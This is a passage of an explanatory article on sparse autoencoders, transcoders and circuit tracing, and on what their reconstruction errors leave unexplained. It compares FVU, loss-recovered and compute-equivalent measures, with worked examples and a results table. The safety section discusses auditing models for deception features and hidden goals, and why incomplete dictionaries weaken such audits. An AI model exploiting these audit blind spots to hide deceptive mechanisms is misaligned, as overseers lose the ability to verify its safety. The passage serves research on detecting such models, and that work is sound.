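# What sparse-dictionary and circuit explanations of neural networks leave unexplained

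## How sparse dictionaries and circuits explain a network, and what they leave out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Programmers don't write the steps a network follows. Training adjusts its parameters until the outputs are good, so researchers have to reconstruct the steps afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A standard tool for taking language models apart is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates the network's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In practice, the sum never matches the state exactly. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter" and disagree about what it contains and how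 much it matters.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer the network holds one vector per token, a list of numbers that runs to a few thousand entries in mid-sized models. This vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

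m = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h′ = m + MLP(m)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their outputs to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. "Residual" here does not refer to the part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

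Interpreting a network neuron by neuron, where a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, sometimes works in image models. Researchers have found neurons in them that respond to curves or to dog snouts. The approach mostly fails in language models because a typical neuron is "polysemantic", meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, are also polysemantic.

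The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the vector has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or one step of computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. One of their networks had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored extra features at angles to one another. The drawback is interference, because when one feature fires, its neighbours appear to fire weakly too. But features that fire rarely seldom fire together, and a nonlinear step that sets small values to zero can remove most of the interference.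 Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles, so a large model could in principle hold far more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real models.

Suppose the picture is right. An activation is then a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

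where each w is a direction and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. To read the activation is to find the directions and the strengths. Algebra alone cannot do this, since with more directions than dimensions many different sums give the same vector. The extra assumption that settles the matter is sparsity: of all the features a network has, only a few are active on any one token. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning.

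### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that researchers train on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. Its job is to turn an activation x into a long list z of mostly zeros, and then to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the two steps are

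encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices and b is a learned offset. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The encoder scores every latent against the activation, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Gao and colleagues built a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built one with about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model.

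TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance. A common alternative lets that number vary from token to token. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With no fixed k, something else has to hold the number of active latents down, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

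loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The term ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of z. Its average over many tokens is L0, the usual measure of how sparse a dictionary's descriptions are. Older SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths instead. Training could lower that penalty by shrinking every strength, so the reconstructions came out systematically too weak. Penalising the count avoids this shrinkage, but the count changes in whole steps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this by estimating the slope of the average loss from the scores that fall close to the threshold.

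The weight λ, or the choice of k, sets the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. For a given training method and dictionary size, a shorter description normally means a worse reconstruction. Reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, as Gao and colleagues point out, but the description is then no easier to read than the raw vector. The person training the dictionary therefore partly chooses how much is left unexplained.

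Whatever the choice, the bookkeeping is exact:

x = x̂ + e

The error vector e is by definition whatever the reconstruction missed. A small case shows how it works. Take an activation with four coordinates, x = (4, 2, 1, 2), and let two latents fire. One has the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and strength 4, the other has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 2. With the offset at zero, the decoder returns

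x̂ = 4·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, 1.2, 1.6, 0)

e = x − x̂ = (0, 0.8, −0.6, 2)

The squared length of e is 0 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 4 = 5, so its norm (its length) is √5, about 2.24. The squared length of x is 16 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 25. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the error's variance divided by the activation's variance. If activations average to zero over the data set, this token contributes 5/25, or 0.2, so the dictionary has explained 80% of the variance for this token.

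Most of that error is in the fourth coordinate, where neither active latent has a component. Adding a dictionary entry along (0, 0, 0, 1) and allowing a third active latent would reduce the error to (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) and the ratio to 1/25, or 0.04. The remaining error would persist because the latent along (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) fits the middle two coordinates only roughly.

In practice researchers compute the FVU over a large sample of tokens, which can hide the tokens a dictionary handles badly. If the next token has a squared length of 75 and again an error of 5, the pooled FVU is 10/100, or 0.1, which hides the first token's 0.2. Templeton and colleagues reported that their three dictionaries used fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35. Researchers also replace x with x̂ in the running network and measure how much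 of the increase in loss from deleting the activation this avoids ("loss recovered").

A latent is something the dictionary learns in training, while a feature is something the network itself uses, and the two may not match. Many papers, including most of Anthropic's, call both "features".

### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes a state of the network but not how the network got from one state to the next. A transcoder is a sparse model of that step. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its loss contains ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² where an SAE's contains ‖x − x̂‖². *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that the direct influence of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is the product of two numbers: how strongly the earlier latent is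 active on the current input, and how well its output direction lines up with the direction the later latent reads. The second number depends only on weights, so it holds for every input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, researchers can measure such a connection only one input at a time. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Dunefsky and colleagues compared one latent's input direction with the whole vocabulary and found that the best matches were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". They could therefore tell that the latent detects mostly Polish surnames without running any text through the model. A transcoder also leaves an error, which is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's output. Researchers use two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) relies on these, with 163,840 latents in each.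 A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones.

A circuit is a set of network parts or features, together with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the circuit they drew, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed latents that promote the first letter of that word, and these in turn feed a latent that promotes "DAG". This kind of diagram, called an attribution graph, shows how much each active latent and input token contributed to the output for one prompt. It also includes "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to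 reconstruct. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A published circuit is therefore an incomplete account, because the transcoder fails to reconstruct some of the network's computation and pruning removes part of the graph.

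### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In July 2024, Anthropic researcher Chris Olah suggested that most of a network's features could be "dark matter", too rare for dictionary learning to extract. His short note appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin that the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic had by then extracted 13 million features from Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and had information about small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary held, or 1.3 billion or more, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that first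 shows the brightest stars and, as it improves, fainter ones. Features below some level of rarity might never be extracted unless someone finds a far more efficient method. Olah added that these features would also be less important because they are so rare.

The argument infers what features a model has from what it can say. That inference is weak, because a network could represent a coffee shop by combining a neighbourhood, a kind of business and a name, with no direction reserved for that one shop. Counts from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries give firmer support. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of that paper, reports that the model could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Chemical elements mentioned frequently in the training data almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not.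 Larger dictionaries consistently had latents for rarer concepts, which suggests that the network had directions for these concepts that the smaller dictionaries missed. The cut-off was roughly predictable. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of its working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents (the other 22 million or so had stopped firing), so its cut-off was a little below one in 12 million. If the rule holds, catching concepts half as common takes about twice as many working latents.

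*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" more broadly than Olah does, for all the unexplained variance in the activations, which is what the FVU measures. This includes rare features that the dictionary never learned and anything else that a short sum of fixed directions fails to capture, such as dense structure, noise, or the encoder's mistakes about which latents should fire. The paper was partly motivated by a result from Gao and colleagues, whose curves of error against dictionary size fitted much better with a constant term added. That term represents a minimum error that larger dictionaries would approach but never go below. A large enough dictionary could in principle capture the rare features that Olah had in mind, but some of the remaining error might persist at any dictionary size. To find out, Engels and colleagues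 split the error into linear and nonlinear parts.

These quantities can differ widely. A feature might fire on only one token in a hundred million and, when it does, contribute as much squared length as a typical activation has in total. Missing it entirely would raise a dictionary's FVU by 0.00000001, which no one would notice. A billion missing features might well raise the FVU visibly, but one still couldn't tell from the FVU what any one of them does. Conversely, a dictionary could have a high FVU because of diffuse noise and yet contain every feature that affects the model's behavior.

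### Why the remainder matters for safety

Interest in a complete list of features goes back to Elhage and colleagues' hope of finding grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing gives weak grounds, since the model might still do so on an input that no tester tried. They proposed enumerating all the model's features, which would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". With such a list, researchers could make statements that begin "no feature in this network …" and catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They described this as a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, which is less than a proof that a model is safe.

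They also saw that the useful safety claim is that no deception features take part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no such features, because a model that represents the world will represent lying. Templeton and colleagues later supported this by finding latents related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, an ordinary commercial model. They warned against reading much into these latents, because knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and both differ from lying. Establishing the useful claim therefore requires identifying both the features and the circuits they act through, and a gap in either can invalidate it.

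Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, restated the hope with more reservations. He wrote that if researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scale, a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. It requires a complete set of features, and the dictionaries that followed a year later were incomplete.

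Failing to find a feature is strong evidence that it is absent only if the search was likely to find it had it been present. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model contains some harmful feature, and searches a dictionary that would include such a feature 60% of the time, the same rate as for London boroughs. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the suspicion to about 4%. With a detection rate of 99%, it would fall to about 0.1%. If the feature is too rare for the dictionary to resolve, the detection rate is near zero and the suspicion stays at about 10%, however many latents the auditor has inspected.

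Nobody can infer that detection rate from the FVU, for the same reasons that Olah's dark matter differs from that of Engels and colleagues. The rate also depends on the data, because a dictionary learns from a sample of activations, usually on ordinary text, and a mechanism that responds only to an unusual trigger may never have been active in that sample. Elhage and colleagues wrote that useful statements about safety need accounts that hold for all the inputs a model normally sees and for inputs outside that range.

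## Measurements of how large the unexplained part is

Researchers measure the unexplained part in three main ways. They compare the error vector with the activation to get the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They splice the reconstruction into the network and record how much worse the network predicts. They also estimate how much less training compute would produce a model that predicts equally badly. These measures can differ greatly for the same dictionary. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder into GPT-4, the standard "loss recovered" score was 98.2%, yet the model predicted only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

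### Loss after splicing

A language model's loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 13.5%, on the correct token, and a loss of 3 nats to about 5%. The added loss is the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the model's activations at one layer.

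The FVU weights all squared error equally, whether or not later layers use the direction it lies in, while added loss reflects an error only if it changes the model's predictions. For TopK dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents, Gao and colleagues found that added loss follows a clean power law in the squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK dictionaries increased GPT-2 small's loss less than dictionaries with other activation functions did.

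Many papers rescale the added loss into a score between 0 and 1:

loss recovered = (loss when deleted − loss when spliced) / (loss when deleted − original loss)

"Deleted" usually means that the researchers set the whole activation to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE spliced in and to 13 with the activation deleted. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. Despite this high score, splicing in the SAE makes the model much worse, lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%.

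The score is high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Zeroing it halfway through a network removes everything the earlier layers computed about the text, including the identity of the current token. The resulting loss of 13 nats is worse than that of guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. Almost any reconstruction beats this baseline. If the original model's loss stays at 2 and its loss with the SAE stays at 3, the score falls to 75% when the zeroed loss is 6 and to 50% when it is 4, even though the SAE is no worse.

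The baseline also depends on where the SAE sits. Deleting one MLP's output usually does far less harm than deleting the residual stream, because the stream still carries the outputs of other components to later layers. Scores from different sites therefore aren't comparable, and readers can't calculate the added loss from a score unless the paper also reports the underlying losses. Gao and colleagues objected to the measure on these grounds in 2024 and reported their own score, 98.2%, in a footnote.

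GPT-2 small had a loss of about 3.3 nats, and an early set of SAEs kept it just under 3.6 when a single SAE replaced the activation at one layer. Measured against uniform guessing, that would be about 96% of the loss recovered. But the 0.3-nat increase is roughly the gap in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, two open models that differ almost sevenfold in size. This comparison is loose because the losses were measured on different texts and the models tokenize text differently.

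### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to express the damage in terms of training compute. They used a family of models trained with different amounts of compute to plot loss against compute, then found the point on that curve that matched the large model's loss with the SAE in place. They reported the compute at that point as a fraction of the large model's own training compute. With the 16-million-latent dictionary in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

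A small increase in loss can correspond to a large cut in training compute, because language models improve slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Moving from a loss of 2 to a loss of 3 then corresponds to dividing compute by (3/2)²⁰, or about 3,300. The model with 91% of its loss recovered would therefore predict about as well as one trained with 1/3,300 of the compute. The same added loss is more serious in a better model. Under this rule, an added half nat corresponds to about eight times less compute if the loss goes from 4.5 to 5.0, and more than 300 times less if it goes from 1.5 to 2.0. Real curves have other exponents and flatten out towards a floor, so these numbers are only illustrative.

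The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison than the GPT-2 one because they all trained on the same amount of text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report losses on Wikipedia text of 2.967 for the intact Pythia-6.9B and 3.190 for the intact Pythia-1.4B. Splicing a single SAE into one layer halfway through Pythia-6.9B raised its loss to 3.205, slightly above that of the intact Pythia-1.4B, a model a fifth of its size. The SAE in Pythia-1.4B added 0.108 nats, much less than the 0.763-nat gap between that model and Pythia-160M, the next smaller model they tested. Both dictionaries were small, so these results are little evidence of what a large one could do.

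The compute measure requires a suitable family of models, which few researchers outside the big laboratories have. Without one, converting loss to compute is guesswork. The measure also matches only average loss, so two models that it rates as equal may make different mistakes. A model that received a tenth of the training has learned less of everything, whereas a spliced model might keep some rare skills but do badly on common words.

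Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much a bad result matters. Some want SAEs for explaining one narrow behaviour, or for monitoring and steering a model, and these uses don't require the model with the SAE spliced in to be competitive. Others reply that almost any decomposition reconstructs well on a narrow enough set of inputs, so a good fit there is weak evidence that the latents match the quantities the network computes with. A claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" covers every input, so a good fit on a narrow set is not enough to support it.

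### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

The fitted curves of Gao and colleagues give an idea of how far larger dictionaries can reduce the FVU. For n latents and a fixed number k of active ones, the curve has the form

FVU = A·n⁻ᵃ + c

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows and the constant c does not. All three numbers depend on k. For GPT-4 with k = 128, the published coefficients work out to roughly

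FVU ≈ 2.14·n⁻⁰·²² + 0.18

By this formula, a dictionary with a million latents leaves an FVU of about 0.28, and one with 16 million leaves about 0.23. Three quarters of the second figure is the constant term, which adding latents does not reduce. Halving the rest takes about 23 times as many latents. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant slowly, from about 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128.

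The curve describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving. The team lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE that far, so the 10% figure might have been somewhat better with more training. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n⁰·⁶⁵, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary's size requires about 57% more tokens, and each token also takes more compute to process.

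Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why the fitted curve should include a constant. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, at the extreme, unstructured noise, in which case a dictionary could reduce the error only very slowly. The constant is also an extrapolation, so the data can't rule out that the error eventually falls below it. Engels and colleagues later fitted their own curve to study what such a constant error consists of.

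With k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less. If that pattern has continued, a dictionary size that was adequate for a 2024 model would leave more unexplained in a larger successor.

The figures for production models, 10% for GPT-4 and the FVU of at most 0.35 that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, both date from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those models. Nobody outside the two companies can repeat the measurements, because they require the models' weights, which neither company has published. Gao and colleagues released their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they released only a viewer for browsing the latents. The two figures also can't be used to judge which model's dictionary was better, because the GPT-4 figure is a share of compute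 and the Claude figure is a share of variance.

### Recent figures for open models

Open models are easier to study, and several groups have released suites of dictionaries for them, including Google's Gemma Scope 2 in 2025 and Qwen Scope in 2026. The suites are hard to compare because their makers prepare the activations differently before training. Delisle and Tan trained their own dictionaries for ten models with a single recipe, so their results are easier to compare. The table below covers nine of these models. Each dictionary is a TopK SAE at the middle layer of its model, with four latents per dimension, trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. These dictionaries are tiny compared with those for GPT-4 or Claude, so the figures illustrate how the measures behave and should not be taken as the best that current methods achieve.

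| Model | Layer (from 0) | Latents | L0 | FVU | FVU without the top direction | Original loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 of 12 | 3,072 | 64 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 3.96 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 of 6 | 2,048 | 64 | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 4.54 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 of 12 | 3,072 | 64 | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 3.95 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 8,192 | 64 | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 3.19 | 0.108 |
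| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 32 | 16,384 | 64 | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 2.97 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 16,384 | 64 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 2.73 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 14,336 | 64 | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 2.51 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 9,216 | 64 | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 3.11 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 14,336 | 64 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 2.88 | 0.080 |

The losses are in nats per token. The FVU columns are averages over three to five training runs, measured on 200,000 test tokens. The added loss comes from one run and about 18,000 predictions on other text, so small differences in the last column mean little.

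Gemma-2-9B has 180 times the FVU of Qwen-2.5-7B but a smaller added loss. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between FVU and added loss is about −0.1. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but among these, FVU was no better than chance at predicting which model has the largest added loss from splicing.

In a newer suite of dictionaries, explained variance and added loss similarly did not always change together within single models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For Qwen3-1.7B, they used about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and aimed for an L0 of 80 or 160. Doubling L0 hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the added loss. In Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for the attention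 outputs explained a large share of the variance, noticeably more than those for the MLP outputs in the middle layers, but splicing in the MLP dictionaries harmed the model's predictions less.

Each of these figures is for one dictionary at one place in the network. An explanation that follows a computation from layer to layer needs dictionaries at many places, and their errors may compound, as they can when cross-layer transcoders replace every MLP at once.

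### How a few very large activations dominate the variance

Part of the disagreement in the table comes from massive activations. These are enormous values that occur in many language models, in a few coordinates of the activation and at a few positions, often the first token. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from later tokens regardless of their own meaning. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few massive activations can account for most of it.

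Delisle and Tan measured this with the first principal component, the single direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of their models it accounted for roughly 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is that share, the FVU splits exactly:

FVU = w·(FVU along the top direction) + (1 − w)·(FVU in all other directions)

A dictionary can rebuild one dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds 99.888% of the total variance (w = 0.99888). The dictionary leaves 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained, but those directions hold only 0.112% of the total. The dictionary therefore explains about 99.96% of the total variance (1 − 0.00112 × 0.33).

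The dominant direction is part of the activation, so a dictionary arguably deserves credit for reconstructing it. Deleting the direction raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so it matters to the model. In some models, though, it has little to do with the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B with the average for the token's position, the loss barely changed. In those models, a dictionary gets nearly all of its explained variance from something close to a position marker. The same replacement raised Qwen's loss to 4.44, so there the direction carries information about more than position. Reporting explained variance both with and without the dominant direction avoids having to decide how much credit the dictionary deserves for it.

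A dictionary can also improve while its explained variance barely changes. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training Qwen's dictionary and restored it afterwards, the added loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, while explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. Leaving out the dominant direction still doesn't make the FVU a good predictor of added loss. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two rises only to about 0.15.

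How much a dominant direction affects a released dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) depends on how its makers prepared the data. In the median Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the FVU without the dominant direction is 2.1 times the ordinary FVU. For Qwen Scope, the median ratio is about 99, but it falls to about 1.03 when the unusually large activations, about 0.8% of the total, are removed from the test data. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small first rescale every activation to the same length. For one such dictionary, Delisle and Tan compute a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals. An FVU therefore means little unless the paper also reports how the activations were scaled and which tokens were left out.

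### What an average hides

The amount that dictionaries leave unexplained varies considerably between layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved towards the end. They suggest that the layers just after the first two mix features more strongly, but they didn't test this. An average over all layers would hide the poor results there, and any explanation that passes through those layers is limited by the quality of their dictionaries.

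The dominant direction also distorts comparisons of FVU between layers. In Pythia-160M it accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. Three dictionaries that reconstructed this direction perfectly and left 15% of the other variance unexplained would have FVUs of about 0.135, 0.011 and 0.082 at those layers. The second would look more than ten times better than the first, although all three explain the same share of the other variance.

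The amount of unexplained error also varies between tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations had about 18 times as much squared error outside the dominant direction as ordinary tokens, and accounted for about a quarter of all such error. In GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest activations have less of this error than the rest. Added loss can be just as uneven. An average of 0.08 nats, as for Gemma-2-9B, could come from a small increase on every token, or from 0.05 nats on 99% of tokens and 3 nats on the remaining 1%, where the model would be close to useless.

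The measurements also depend on the choice of text. Delisle and Tan trained and tested on Wikipedia, and He and colleagues on educational web pages, even though their models are tuned for conversation. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 64 tokens of context at a time and acknowledged that this may be too short for its most interesting behaviour to appear. A dictionary that scores well on such text may not work on long conversations or code. Even with the right mixture of text, rare failures would barely change the average loss. If splicing added 10 nats of loss on one token in 100,000 and none elsewhere, the average would rise by 0.0001 nats, far less than the differences between dictionaries that researchers usually report.

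## Analyses of the error vector: what it contains and what it does to the model

The measures above give only the size of the error. Engels and colleagues examined its contents by testing how much of the error vector a linear formula could predict from the activation. In the best case the formula scored 72%, where 100% would be a perfect prediction. If the encoder's mistakes were haphazard, the score would have been close to zero, because an encoder that keeps a few dozen latents out of many thousands is strongly nonlinear.

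### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit their formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. The 329 dictionaries came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites. Dropping the early tokens also removed most of the massive activations in Llama 3.1 8B, which occur mainly at the first position. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out that position alone cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

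For each dictionary, Engels and colleagues found the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to the error vector e. Whatever this prediction misses is a second vector n:

e = Bx + n

Bx is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error. The fitted formula also contains a constant offset, which doesn't affect the argument.

The earlier four-coordinate example, in which the activation (4, 2, 1, 2) had the error (0, 0.8, −0.6, 2), shows how linear and nonlinear error can arise. If no latent in the dictionary has a component along the fourth coordinate, the error's fourth entry always equals the activation's, and a matrix can copy it across. A missing feature therefore produces linear error, at least when its direction overlaps little with those of other features. The middle two entries depend on whether the latent along (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) fires. If it does, the error contains only the part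 of those coordinates that lies off that direction; otherwise it contains both in full. No single matrix can compute the error from the activation in both cases, so part of this error is nonlinear.

The score for predicting the error vector is R², the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. It ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more active latents. The paper's abstract summarizes this as "about half", a figure from the middle of the range that averages over tokens on which the prediction may do well or badly, so it doesn't show that researchers understand half of every error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that Engels and colleagues took the mean of a separate R² for each coordinate, so a coordinate with tiny errors counts as much as one with huge errors. If an error has two coordinates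 with variances of 9 and 1, and a prediction accounts for 10% of the first variance and 90% of the second, the mean R² is 50%, but the prediction accounts for only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%.

Predicting the error also does not explain what it represents. The activation always determines the error exactly, because the SAE's reconstruction depends only on the activation. The finding is only that a linear map can predict part of the error. In Gemma 2 9B, that map is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix with nearly 13 million unlabeled entries.

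The abstract's other main figure, "> 90%", concerns only the error's length. Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of the error for each token, with an R² mostly between 70% and 95%. The fit was poor in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's loss on the token, did worse, although token identity did better in the earliest layers. These predictions can identify which tokens a dictionary will reconstruct badly, but not what it will miss there.

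The squared length of a vector x can be a linear function of x if x is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose two such features have unit directions w₁ and w₂ and strengths 3 and 2, and the probe is a = 3w₁ + 2w₂. When both features are on, a·x and the squared length of x are both 9 + 4 = 13. When only the first is on, both are 9. With graded strengths or overlapping directions, the match is only approximate. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret the high scores as a sign that the error consists largely of sparse, nearly perpendicular features that the dictionary has not learned. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the test doesn't identify any of those features.

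Larger dictionaries also make their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. For each token, multiplying a small dictionary's squared error by a constant predicts a large dictionary's error well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) finds a similar pattern with a rather different method, a sparse replacement for attention layers that imitates the attention heads. On about 10,000 tokens in Pythia-160M, the sizes of this method's errors correlate with those of SAE errors. Some of the difficulty thus seems to come from the activations themselves rather than from one particular dictionary.

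### The fitted floor

Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has SAEs of many sizes, so Engels and colleagues could fit a curve of FVU against the number of latents n, holding the number of active latents near 60. The coefficients, as Shi and colleagues give them, are

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

The formula gives an FVU of about 0.31 at 16,000 latents, 0.25 at 131,000 and 0.22 at a million. Sixteen million latents would bring it to 0.20 and a billion to 0.19. The FVU can't fall below the formula's constant, 0.186, and halving the part above that constant takes about nine times as many latents.

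At this layer, and at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, even on individual tokens. At 16,000 latents the two parts are about equal, which puts the nonlinear part very roughly at 0.15. If it stays there, its share of the error rises from half at 16,000 latents to about two thirds at a million and about four fifths at the floor. The rest of the floor, roughly 0.03 or 0.04, would be linear error that widening the dictionary does not remove.

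This floor is an extrapolation, like the constant in Gao and colleagues' curve. Over a sixtyfold range of widths, a curve with a floor can look much like one that keeps falling more and more slowly. The floor also does not hold at every sparsity, since the nonlinear part shrinks when more latents may fire. At four other layers in the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat as width increased, though the suite has too few dictionaries there to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues add that no theorem about superposition implies such a floor for an SAE, whose encoder is nonlinear, and that a different method of recovering features might not have one.

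### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues proposed a model of the error to explain the split:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

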